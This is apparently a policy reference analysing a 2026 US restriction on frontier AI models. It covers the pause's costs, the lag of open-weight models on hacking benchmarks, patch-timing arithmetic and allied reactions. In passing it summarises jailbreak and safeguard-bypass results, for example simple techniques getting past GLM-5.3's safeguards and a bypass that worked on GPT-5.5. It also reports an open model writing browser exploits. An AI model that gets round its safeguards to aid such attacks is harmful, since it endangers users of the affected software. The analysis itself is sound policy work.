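Better tools for finding flaws also address only some breaches. Verizon's annual study of data breaches, cited by the law firm CMS, found that 31% of breaches in its latest data began when attackers exploited a vulnerability. That was the most common way in, ahead of stolen passwords and other credentials for the first time in 19 years. The other 69% began in other ways, so repairing flaws faster would not have prevented the initial break-in.

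### Was a short pause cheap?

The government argues that a brief interruption did less harm than a misused model would have. The White House called the controls "a last resort" after a warning from "a highly credible trusted partner", according to CEPA. When Commerce readmitted the first institutions, its spokesman, Benno Kass, stressed that this had taken "just two weeks". In *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, the commentator mtslive thought that Fable 5 might well pose less risk than many open models, but gave officials some benefit of the doubt because they had acted on urgent information from a trusted company.

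The argument is easier to judge as a comparison. A pause is worth its cost if

*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the amount by which the pause reduces the probability of a serious attack, *L* is the damage such an attack would do and *C* is the cost of the pause. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack would do $20 billion of damage and that the pause makes it less likely by one in a thousand. The pause is then worth up to $20 million. Nobody has shown that defenders lost that much in June, so the government's argument deserves to be taken seriously.

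Its weak point is *p*. An attacker who can get the same help from GPT-5.5 or Kimi is almost as dangerous without Fable 5, and multiplying a huge *L* by a *p* close to zero still gives a small number. *p* was probably very small for Fable 5, judging by the evidence about the Amazon bypass. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, notes that officials put no similar controls on GPT-5.5, although the same technique worked on it.

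The case was stronger for Mythos 5, because the public had nothing equal to it. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that officials were also worried that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. But Mythos 5 was already limited to selected partners, so officials could have asked Anthropic to remove the suspect ones. Cutting off every American partner for two weeks did nothing more to address that danger, unless officials thought other partners were compromised too.

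The cost *C* also continued after 30 June. Anthropic's new classifier interrupts harmless programming more often, which affects defenders every day. Stamos cited a blog post in which Niels Provos, a security engineer formerly at Google, argued that companies would now keep an open-weight model as a backup. Setting up and testing a backup takes work, though it also protects a company against ordinary outages. Mayer Brown warned that other cloud-based security tools could face the same treatment if Commerce extended its reasoning.

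Security experts also told Axios that developers might respond by removing abilities that defenders rely on. Later events only partly support this fear. The public version of Fable 5 became more cautious, but OpenAI later gave vetted specialists access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuses far fewer advanced hacking requests. Defenders without vetted access had to use the more cautious versions.

### What data would measure the effect

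Mosk's comparison of firms with and without Mythos Preview comes closest to measuring the effect, but he designed it to study the launch of Glasswing, and a two-week loss of a newer model would be hard to detect in his monthly counts. The high figure for June also does not show that the shutdown was harmless. Companies often take weeks or months to repair a flaw before disclosing it, so if defenders missed flaws in mid-June, the gap in the public record might not have appeared until September.

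His results do allow a rough ceiling for the largest partners. He estimates that access added about 36 disclosures per firm per month, and he counts 13 firms in the programme. If all 13 had lost the whole benefit for 14 days, the delay would have affected

36 × 13 × 14/30 ≈ 220 disclosures.

They probably kept Mythos Preview, so the true number is probably much smaller. The estimate leaves out everyone who used Fable 5 and the other partners, most of which joined only in June.

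A better test would compare Glasswing partners that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June with partners that had to wait. Researchers would need the names on the list, the date each organisation regained access, and the dates it found and repaired each flaw. Officials chose the first group for its importance to the country, so the two groups would differ in other ways. Comparing the change in each organisation's own work would therefore be safer than comparing totals. To learn whether the repairs protected anyone, researchers would also need to know when users installed the patches and which flaws attackers exploited in the meantime.

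Anthropic could help show how losing Fable 5 affected defenders by publishing how many security teams had used it and whether they switched to Opus 4.8, moved to another company or stopped working. It required Fable 5 customers' data to be kept for 30 days, so the details from before the shutdown may have been deleted by mid-July, although it may still have totals. Even complete records would leave the effect uncertain, because three days of use is too short a baseline. The months that foreign partners spent waiting for Mythos 5 would give researchers more to measure.

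## How soon others have the same capability

An 18-day shutdown is too short to give defenders much of a head start, and even a long restriction helps them only until attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere. The most likely source is an open-weight model, because anyone can download one and remove its safeguards. Several groups have measured how far these models lag behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, and most of their estimates for 2026 fall between three and seven months.

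### Epoch AI's estimate for hacking

In October 2026 the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind closed models on hacking tasks, according to Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The estimate uses the index on which Epoch AI had found Mythos Preview to be ahead of the trend. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's closed models GPT-5.4 (157, from March) and GPT-5.5 (162, from April). Closed models therefore passed GLM-5.3's level between March and April, and Epoch counted the months from then to October.

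The measured lag depends on the date of measurement. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, so open-weight models took only about five months to reach that level. No better open-weight model had appeared by mid-October, so the lag had grown by about six weeks.

Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. If GLM-5.3's true score were five points higher, its lag behind closed models would hardly change, because closed models rose from 157 to 165 between March and April. But GLM-5.3 would then match Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 165, so attackers could already download a model as capable.

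Anthropic's researchers think other developers' models can nearly match Mythos Preview at hacking. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, write that comparable models "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3, but other testers also found the model strong. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open model, though still behind the leading models.

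In the most worrying result, GLM-5.3 identified flaws in Firefox from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). It then wrote attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 each. A victim only had to load a web page for the attacker to be able to read files and steal saved passwords. Firefox users have therefore lost much of the protection they had while attackers could get only weaker models.

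All these tests measure ability on tasks researchers chose. They do not show how many attackers have used GLM-5.3 or how often those attackers succeeded.

### Why another estimate is three months

On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind the most advanced closed models, and that Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

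Raschka used general benchmarks, whereas Epoch's October figure is for hacking, where closed models had just improved unusually fast. Epoch's general index also gives a shorter lag than its hacking index. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average lag of four months between January and May. Raschka's and Epoch's figures therefore probably differ partly because they measure different abilities. Timing may explain the rest, since Raschka measured seven weeks later and ranked a different model first.

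The estimated lag also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of roughly 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Public tests may understate the lag because developers can tune models to them, or the models may have seen the answers in training. A cautious planner could therefore reasonably assume a lag of three months, but that figure is weak evidence of how far behind open models are on exploits.

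### The British results over time

Similar hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the lag between open models and the frontier is shrinking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that open models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier, while the 2026 models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were 4 to 7 months behind.

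The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The higher figure comes from simulated networks that a model must break into step by step, where GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so its results may slightly understate their abilities.

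In July the institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows that open models were improving quickly but were still far behind the best American models. In the 32-step attack on a company network that the institute had also used to test Mythos Preview, K3 completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for those American models. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts.

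K3 did worse at writing exploits. In 41 tasks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best closed models did so in about 20. Someone looking only at the network test might have concluded that K3 was close to Mythos Preview, which had finished the same attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April.

| Source | What the tests cover | Lag of the best open-weight models |
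|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from early to mid-2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, January–May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, mostly exploit writing | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |

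### The same ability gets cheaper

An attacker also has to pay to run a model. AISI compared pairs of models by their cost on tasks that both solved every time. In one pair, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. DeepSeek V4-Pro came out about five months after Opus 4.5, so the price of solving those tasks fell by a factor of about 45 in that time.

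That factor overstates the general fall in cost because it uses developers' advertised prices and leaves out tasks on which the cheaper model sometimes fails. On the simulated company network, V4-Pro was much cheaper per run but got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, itself not a leading model for hacking. Still, at 28 cents a task, an attacker can afford to fail often and to try the same method on thousands of targets.

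### Could GPT-5.5 already find the flaws?

Critics of the June order argued that attackers did not need to wait for open models, because GPT-5.5 was already public and could find the same flaws as Fable 5. GPT-5.5 also came close to Mythos Preview in some tests. On the British institute's expert-level puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error, according to gentic.news. GPT-5.4 scored 52.4%. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview are also only three points apart on Epoch's index, though Mythos Preview had a clear lead on ExploitBench.

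These scores measure what the models can do when they don't refuse requests. UK AISI and CAISI, for example, switched off the American models' safeguards for their tests. Someone using the ordinary GPT-5.5 would have had to get around its refusals. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks by late June. Only vetted customers could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, so this result does not support the critics' case.

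The critics were probably right about the flaws in Amazon's report, since weaker models found them in Anthropic's later tests. This does not show that GPT-5.5 could match a Mythos model at searching a large program for unknown flaws and turning them into complete attacks. CAISI could have settled the narrower question about the flaws in Amazon's report by running Amazon's requests on GPT-5.5 and publishing the results.

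### What the lags mean for repairs

The repair formula from the start of this reference is 1 − exp(−*t*/*T*), with invented average repair times (*T*) of 60 days for admitted defenders and 180 days for excluded ones. With a head start (*t*) of 90 days, close to Raschka's lag, admitted defenders would repair about 78% of the flaws and excluded ones about 39%. With 195 days, the middle of Epoch's range, they would repair about 96% and 66%.

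Some real data can replace the invented times. Open-source maintainers' early progress in fixing the flaws Anthropic reported implies a *T* of about 92 or 200 days, depending on how old the reports were.

| Average repair time | Repaired after 90 days | Repaired after 195 days |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days (invented, admitted defenders) | 78% | 96% |
| 92 days (maintainers, if reports were two weeks old) | 62% | 88% |
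| 180 days (invented, excluded defenders) | 39% | 66% |
| 200 days (maintainers, if reports were a month old) | 36% | 62% |

These maintainers were getting reports directly from Anthropic, yet on the slower estimate they did worse than the excluded defenders in the hypothetical example. The data come from the programme's first weeks, so the maintainers may have sped up since.

A patch also has to reach users. Suppose that writing one takes 60 days on average and installing it takes another 60. The share of flaws both patched and installed is then

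1 − (1 + *t*/60) × exp(−*t*/60)

which is 44% after 90 days and 84% after 195. The wait for installation costs defenders far more under the short lag than under the long one.

The formula also assumes that defenders learn of every flaw on the first day, but in practice they keep finding new ones. Epoch AI counted about 1,550 high- and critical-severity flaws that notable organisations published in June, more than three times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. If defenders find flaws at a steady rate throughout a 90-day head start and take 60 days on average to write a patch, they will have written patches for only 48% of the flaws when it ends, not counting the time users take to install them. With 195 days, they would have written patches for 70%.

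### What could shorten the head start

Anyone who stole the weights of a restricted model would have the same model as the defenders, who would immediately lose their head start over the thief. The thief could also remove the model's safeguards. The lag measurements don't account for this risk because they track only models that developers release.

Developers can also use distillation, which means training their own model on a rival's answers. This is slower than stealing the rival's model but needs no break-in. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, did not respond to Axios, and similar scores cannot prove where a model's training data came from. If distillation explains part of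 the catching up, restricting remote access to the best model would deny its answers to rival developers as well as keep attackers out. Rivals could still train on answers from the public models just below it.

A developer may not need a new base model to make large gains. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 uses the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". Post-training is the training that follows a model's first and usually largest round. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only two months after GLM-5.2. Officials who watch for huge new training runs could miss such an improvement.

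Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can get its capabilities. Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launching the model. Z.ai waited two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3 while vetted security partners evaluated it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Under the repair formula, defenders with access to a model would fix about 21% of a batch of vulnerabilities in two weeks, and defenders without access would fix 7%.

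### What could lengthen it

Chinese developers make the strongest open models, but having less computing power makes it harder for them to catch up. About 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Limited computing power does less to stop an attacker once a model's weights are available, as the $1,000 Firefox attacks show.

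The published lags may also be too short, because they are counted from each closed model's release. Developers have their models for some time before that, so the best model in existence is usually more capable than the best publicly tested one. This extra time helps defenders only if the developer gives them early access or has its own staff use the model to repair other people's software.

A capable model also needs a competent operator. The simulated networks give the model a way in and contain a deliberately placed route to the target. A real attacker has to choose a victim, get in, avoid detection and make money from the attack.

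Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that most criminal groups are not held back by any single task, such as writing a brilliant exploit. A model running on their own machines could help with many ordinary tasks at once, with no provider watching, and one operator could manage a team of hacking agents through a whole break-in. If Saxe is right, attackers had much of what they needed in June 2026, and the time until an open model equals Mythos Preview is the wrong measure for ordinary crime. It is still the right measure for attacks that depend on new exploits against well-maintained software.

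### What exempting open models does

The White House's voluntary framework reportedly covers only closed models. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington debated banning open models over the summer but decided against it. In August, however, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models.

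There are good reasons to exempt open models. The US government cannot recall published weights, and it has little power over Chinese developers such as Z.ai and Moonshot. Holding back American open models would not deny attackers much, since the best of them is about three months behind the best Chinese open model on general benchmarks. Defenders also use open models. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated a breach involving OpenAI's models, safeguards stopped the leading American models from helping, so the company used the open model GLM-5.2 instead.

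But the exemption puts the strictest control on the models that are easiest to supervise, which are the ones running on their developers' servers. An American developer could also avoid the review by publishing a model's weights, and the government would then have less control than if there were no review.

A restriction on a closed model can keep a real advantage from attackers only until an open model catches up. After that, it mainly burdens defenders who follow the rules, much as the limits on American encryption did once foreign products of equal strength were available. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that governments could no longer keep such abilities from malicious users. That was premature for exploit writing, since Kimi K3 was far behind in the joint British and American tests a month later. Uren also overlooked that closed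 models keep improving. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 171 on Epoch's index, 11 points above GLM-5.3, so a restriction on the newest models could still delay attackers by some months even after the one on Mythos Preview had lost most of its purpose.

Officials could write rules that lift a restriction once an open-weight model matches the restricted one on agreed tests. CAISI already does much of this comparison. In July it found that GLM-5.2 was less capable at hacking than the public models GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and in September it published an assessment of GLM-5.3. The June order and the letters to Anthropic do not make access depend on such results.

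## How other states reacted

The US government restricted Anthropic's models on 12 June 2026 without consulting its allies, and apparently without warning them. The order applied to a bank in Toronto as much as to one in Moscow. Allied governments complained, asked for access and talked about building their own models. Their agreements, purchases and negotiations over the next three months suggest that most of them wanted better terms within the American system more than they wanted to leave it, though officials seldom explain their motives in public.

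### Complaints in the first week

French politicians from across the political spectrum reacted angrily to the order, as Christakis recounts in *The Anthropic episode*. Philippe Latombe, a member of parliament, called it a "kill switch". Jordan Bardella, on the far right, urged support for the French AI developer Mistral, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the far left, spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." The critics included most of the potential candidates for president. Politicians seeking votes have reason to sound alarmed, so these remarks are weak evidence of what the French state intended to do.

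Serving officials reacted more mildly. Thomas Regnier, a spokesperson for the European Commission, said the episode showed why Europe needed to strengthen its technological sovereignty, and that such measures should not discriminate against partners. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, hoped for "intensive co-ordination with the American government" and added that Europe had to catch up, according to The National (2026).

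There is less evidence of how Japan and Canada reacted. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, told Fortune (2026) that the other six G7 members, which include both countries, were "quite annoyed and upset". This is an outsider's description, not a statement by either government.

In India the call for national models came from business. Two days after the order, Kohli (2026) argued in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* that no country should be "one Friday-evening directive away from disruption". She was giving a personal opinion, but she heads an alliance of more than 75 start-ups, some of which might gain from spending on Indian AI. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, an analysis for an Indian policy newsletter, focused more on the executive order of 2 June, which he thought added to the uncertainty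 over who would get frontier models at all.

### What the G7 agreed at Evian

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democratic economies, met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. The restrictions were then three days old. On the first evening, delegates talked to US officials, mainly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, about exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban on foreigners. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) attributes this to three diplomatic sources, who said the partners could be countries or companies.

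It is unclear whose idea the scheme was. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* describes it as a proposal from the allies to Lutnick. The Financial Times, as quoted by Newsquawk, wrote that Lutnick had discussed the proposal with European diplomats. An American offer would have been somewhat better evidence that Washington was ready to make exceptions.

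Two days later the leaders had lunch with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several smaller AI companies. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said it was in the "mutual interest" of both sides for Europeans to use the best models. She also praised American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly, according to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. President Macron warned that nobody would buy American AI if they feared someone could shut it off at any moment.

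The summit did not produce a partner scheme. In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* (2026), Macron listed nine joint statements, none of them about access to AI models. He said that the members would spend the coming months building a "platform for discussion and cooperation" among democracies, with common standards for frontier models, and that ministers would meet in September to finalise it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the leaders did not discuss the order at their meeting and that the meeting had no conclusive result. This is compatible with the reports of informal talks over dinner. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* calls the partner formula a summit compromise, but nobody published any terms.

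The leaders did make some smaller commitments on AI. They asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, quotes promises of "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing models, and of more information sharing through the group's cyber experts. This work might eventually help governments agree on which models are dangerous, but it would not give any of them the right to use one. It was also not new, since in late May, before any restrictions began, the G7's digital ministers had endorsed a common system for companies to report on AI risks.

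### What happened to Europe's request

The best-documented request by an ally came from the EU, on behalf of its cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of talks, and the order ended the offer within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). ENISA did not yet have a working account, so it was not relying on Mythos when the offer ended.

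Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, cites a Bloomberg report that some early testers still had access to the older Mythos Preview, which the order did not cover, and names Dragos and Cisco among them. Whether a defender kept a Mythos model therefore depended partly on when it had joined, which has little to do with how much the US government trusted it.

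On 1 July, the day after Lutnick lifted the controls, Regnier said the Commission looked forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic. He said the Commission had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime (Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026)). OpenAI had already been arranging access to GPT-5.5 for ENISA and NATO in mid-June, while Anthropic's newest models were offline.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Mythos 5 in September, three months after Anthropic promised it, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). The talks lasted five months, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

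The licence requirement was in force for only 18 of the 90 days between the order and the Commission's announcement on 10 September, so it can't have directly caused the delay on the other 72. Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government on international partners after 30 June, so officials may have slowed the process without any public record. Anthropic and ENISA may also have disagreed about terms. RUSI notes that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. ENISA is a different body, but a company might well worry about what one part of the EU would share with another.

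### Does the American framework exclude foreign governments?

The US government has not published its framework for reviewing new models, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that, during the 30-day review, the framework would limit employees' access to a model and require a high-security environment and detailed logs of who used it. It was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. When Axios asked allies about this, the EU declined to comment and the UK did not respond (Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026)). In October, Conner still listed whether developers could share models with other governments as an open question.

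The uncertainty matters most to Britain's AI Security Institute, which Anthropic says helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. If the institute counts as a trusted partner, it would have to wait for the US government to go first. If it does not, a developer might have to choose between showing the institute a model and following the framework. Chatham House warned in July that shutting out foreign safety institutes would weaken the evidence that governments need in a shared emergency.

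Developers' actions since August suggest that there is no complete ban. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a month after the framework was final. In December, the AI Security Institute published results from a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. This is the strongest sign that a foreign government body can still see a leading model early, though Anthropic may have needed permission from Washington. It is not known whether Anthropic or the US government decided to keep Mythos 5.1 from the institute. If American officials decide case by case, an ally could get early access to one model and be refused the next without learning why.

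The Center for American Progress, which opposes the framework, wrote that the secrecy around it "provides no comfort" to US allies. Publishing one sentence on whether allied governments qualify would solve much of this problem without revealing anything about the classified tests.

### Was the order aimed at Europe?

Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, thinks his compatriots misread the order. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone, including Americans. Export law was the strongest tool they could use immediately, and the order singled out foreigners because export law does. As a result, a hospital in Ohio lost Fable 5 at the same moment as one in Lyon. He concludes that the order may have been mistaken or disproportionate, but that it was a security measure and was not directed against Europe.

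He also finds the European reaction somewhat ironic. A government had restricted a powerful model because its safeguards might be failing, which is close to what European politicians have long said governments should do. Some of them claimed that Europe was "better off without these models", which he considers bad advice for anyone defending a hospital or a bank.

This explains the letter of 12 June well, and it fits a US official's account that Lutnick wanted a complete shutdown. It explains the letter of 26 June less well, because by then the government was choosing whom to readmit, and it chose more than 100 American institutions. Nothing in export law stopped Lutnick from adding ENISA or a Canadian power company to that list. One innocent explanation is that American officials already knew the American institutions and could clear them quickly. The remaining controls also ended four days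 later. But for those four days the government chose to treat allies differently from Americans, and Mythos 5 stayed with approved American organisations for some time after that.

Christakis still thinks nationality is a poor test of who is dangerous. He cites a former US official who told the New York Times that it was "absurd" to let advanced AI chips go to China while preventing Canadians from using a leading model inside the United States.

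Washington's motive for withdrawing a model may not matter much to an ally deciding what to buy. CEPA argues that Washington has shown it can withdraw a model from everyone at once, and that allies have no real recourse. Christakis agrees that the dependence is real. A hospital that loses a tool overnight has the same problem whether or not anyone meant to harm it, although a government that acted out of hostility would be more likely to do it again.

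### Did anyone switch suppliers?

Strict controls push buyers towards substitutes and also cut the foreign sales that pay for a company's next product, as Reinsch notes for CSIS. War on the Rocks, an online journal on defence policy, says of the June order that each unpredictable pause in access to American models risks pushing companies and governments towards Chinese ones, which are cheap, easy to deploy and nearly as good.

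RUSI offers some evidence of demand for Chinese models. Alibaba's Qwen was the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face, Singapore's national AI programme was building on it, and Huawei was marketing DeepSeek's models in Africa and Latin America. These examples show that substitutes were available to anyone who wanted to switch. But this was already happening by the time of the order, and people download open models for many reasons, including price. Showing that the order made customers switch would require evidence of cancelled contracts or a fall in American companies' foreign sales, and the developers do not publish lists of their customers.

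Many of the plans that commentators connected with the order were also older than it was.

| Plan or purchase | When it began | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| France's PROQCIMA programme | 2024 | Not a response to the order, and it pays for quantum computers, not AI models |
| The EU's InvestAI fund | February 2025 | Not a response |
| Latam-GPT, a Latin American model | Announced in February 2026 | Not a response |
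| EU plans for AI "gigafactories" and proposed laws on cloud computing, AI and chips | Already public by 17 June 2026 | Too elaborate to have been prepared in five days |
| A "fully sovereign" British frontier model, from a group including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK | Announced around the time of the order | A plan by companies to design a model together |
| ENISA's use of OpenAI's models | Under way by mid-June | A second supplier, also American |
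| The EU's action plan on AI and cybersecurity | July 2026 | Came after the order, but consists mostly of recommendations |

Bitter describes "hundreds of billions" of dollars going to programmes that reduce dependence on the United States, including InvestAI and PROQCIMA. The money may be real, but the June order cannot have caused decisions that governments made one or two years earlier. At most, it made those programmes easier to defend and harder to cut. Comparing their budgets before and after June would help test this, though rapid progress in AI could also explain an increase.

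The July action plan is the most direct evidence of how the EU responded. Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) reports that the plan relied on negotiated access to American models such as Mythos. The EU had no European model that could do the same work. Even the gigafactories, large computing centres for training and running AI, will probably need American chips, according to Al Majalla.

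The EU also moved closer to Washington in other ways. In late June, while the order was still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure the supply chains for AI and critical minerals. An EU delegation was in the United States to prepare a regular dialogue on technology, including frontier models and cybersecurity. But Regnier said that Europe's own legislation "is not up for negotiation."

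A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs for the Canadian AI company Cohere, said he was hearing from governments that they would join Pax Silica, work with American companies where they could, and "build around what we can't." He may have overstated their plans to build around the rest, since Cohere hopes to sell them what they would build with. His account of governments joining Pax Silica and working with American companies matches what the EU did.

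None of this refutes Reinsch, because the June order lasted only 18 days, while the German firm Brokat needed several years to take advantage of American limits on encryption. Companies could also use Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 throughout. If foreign buyers leave, it will show up when large contracts come up for renewal, and the first to leave will probably be those who need a reliable service more than the best model.

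Reinsch also sees the danger of controls that are too loose, but ends by comparing the contest to a marathon and prefers running faster to tripping the other runner. This is reasonable advice for an industry, but it doesn't help a licensing officer decide what to do about a model that someone has just jailbroken.

### What allies gain when rivals are kept out

Few allied leaders asked the United States to give up controlling these models. Macron wanted to keep them from "falling into the hands of authoritarian regimes". European diplomats at Evian, who were asking for access, likewise argued that anyone who did not want China to catch up should set up a circle of partners to exchange innovations, according to The National. At least one European executive, Uljan Sharka, who runs the AI company Domyn, defended the American order. He told Politico that he did not blame Trump, because Anthropic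 had itself advertised how good its models were at finding flaws.

An ally can benefit from a restriction even if it is shut out too. Consider a German hospital under three possible rules:

- If anyone may use the model, the hospital can search its own systems for flaws, but so can a Russian criminal gang.
- If only Americans may use it, the hospital cannot search its systems. The gang can't either, and the hospital still receives patches for Windows and other shared software from American companies that have the model.
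- If Americans and their allies may use it, the hospital has the tool and the gang does not.

The third rule is best for the hospital. Whether the second is better than the first depends on how much the gang can do without the model. In June, when no open-weight model could write exploits nearly as well as Mythos Preview, a German official could reasonably have preferred the second rule. By October, attackers could download GLM-5.3, and the second rule would have kept a tool of Mythos Preview's class from the hospital while doing little to stop the gang. From an ally's point of view, the case for an American-only restriction therefore weakens faster over time than the case for an allied one, because defenders included in the allied restriction can at least use the time before attackers catch up.

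Allies' interests also conflict with one another. Each wants access, but every additional country with access makes it harder to keep attackers out, so a country that already has it has some reason to want few others admitted. Al Majalla warns that the scheme would rank America's partners by how much Washington trusts them, which would give Washington a new source of influence over all of them.

### China

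The June order had little effect on lawful Chinese users, because Anthropic already refused to serve China. It may have affected companies in other countries that had Chinese connections, such as the telecoms firm whose access to Mythos had alarmed the White House. Chinese developers had their own models to sell and could cite the American order as a reason to buy them.

China's most concrete step was its October draft of export controls on AI hacking technology. It is unclear whether the draft was a response to the United States, despite its timing and similar reasoning. China had its own reasons to worry about the spread of such tools. It also had reason to see Mythos as a weapon, since Anthropic's engineers were reportedly helping the NSA use it in operations against adversaries, according to Chatham House.

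Talks between the American and Chinese governments have not produced a way around the restrictions. On 2 October, after a summit with President Xi that had made some progress on AI, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). The same day he announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies. He and Xi discussed AI again in November. Cooperation on safety would not necessarily bring access to models, because two governments can agree to warn each other about AI incidents without opening their models to each other's companies.

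### Terms for allied access

The simplest proposal is to exempt partner countries from the licence requirement, much as the American rules on hacking tools let exporters supply private companies in Germany or Japan without applying for a licence. Officials could publish the list of countries, which a Portuguese water company could check in a minute. But an exemption based on nationality would run into the problem that forced Anthropic to shut down in June. Anthropic would have to identify users such as a Russian in Lisbon, who would still need a licence. The exemption would work better if it covered organisations established in a partner country, as long as the developer checked who owned and controlled them.

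Lutnick's letter of 26 June suggests another method, adding allied organisations to a list by name. The United States could vet each one as closely as it liked. But a water company in an allied country would get on the list only if someone in Washington had heard of it and its own government had asked. Lutnick also kept the right to change the list at any time, so it would be risky for the company to rely on its place when buying a system it expected to use for years.

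Under joint vetting, the Portuguese government would confirm that the water company exists, runs what it claims to run and has staff who can use the model safely. The developer would then open the account and watch for abuse. Governments would first have to agree on what to check, possibly through Macron's platform. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asked for something like this when he told Axios that partners should help to set "similar standards" instead of having them imposed.

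The hardest part would be getting each government to trust the others' checks. The history of spyware licences suggests that a ministry might vouch for a politically connected company, or for its own intelligence service under another name. The United States would probably insist on a veto. A published standard would at least make it obvious when officials were using the veto for other purposes. The developer's logs would also help, because they would make it easy to notice if, for example, a water company was using the model to attack a foreign newspaper.

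RUSI separates three groups that need access for different reasons: governments, independent evaluators and defenders. An evaluator such as Britain's AI Security Institute may need a model with its safeguards off, but only for a few weeks and on isolated machines. A defender needs access for longer but can usually work with some safeguards on. A single list of trusted partners therefore gives at least one of these two groups unsuitable access terms.

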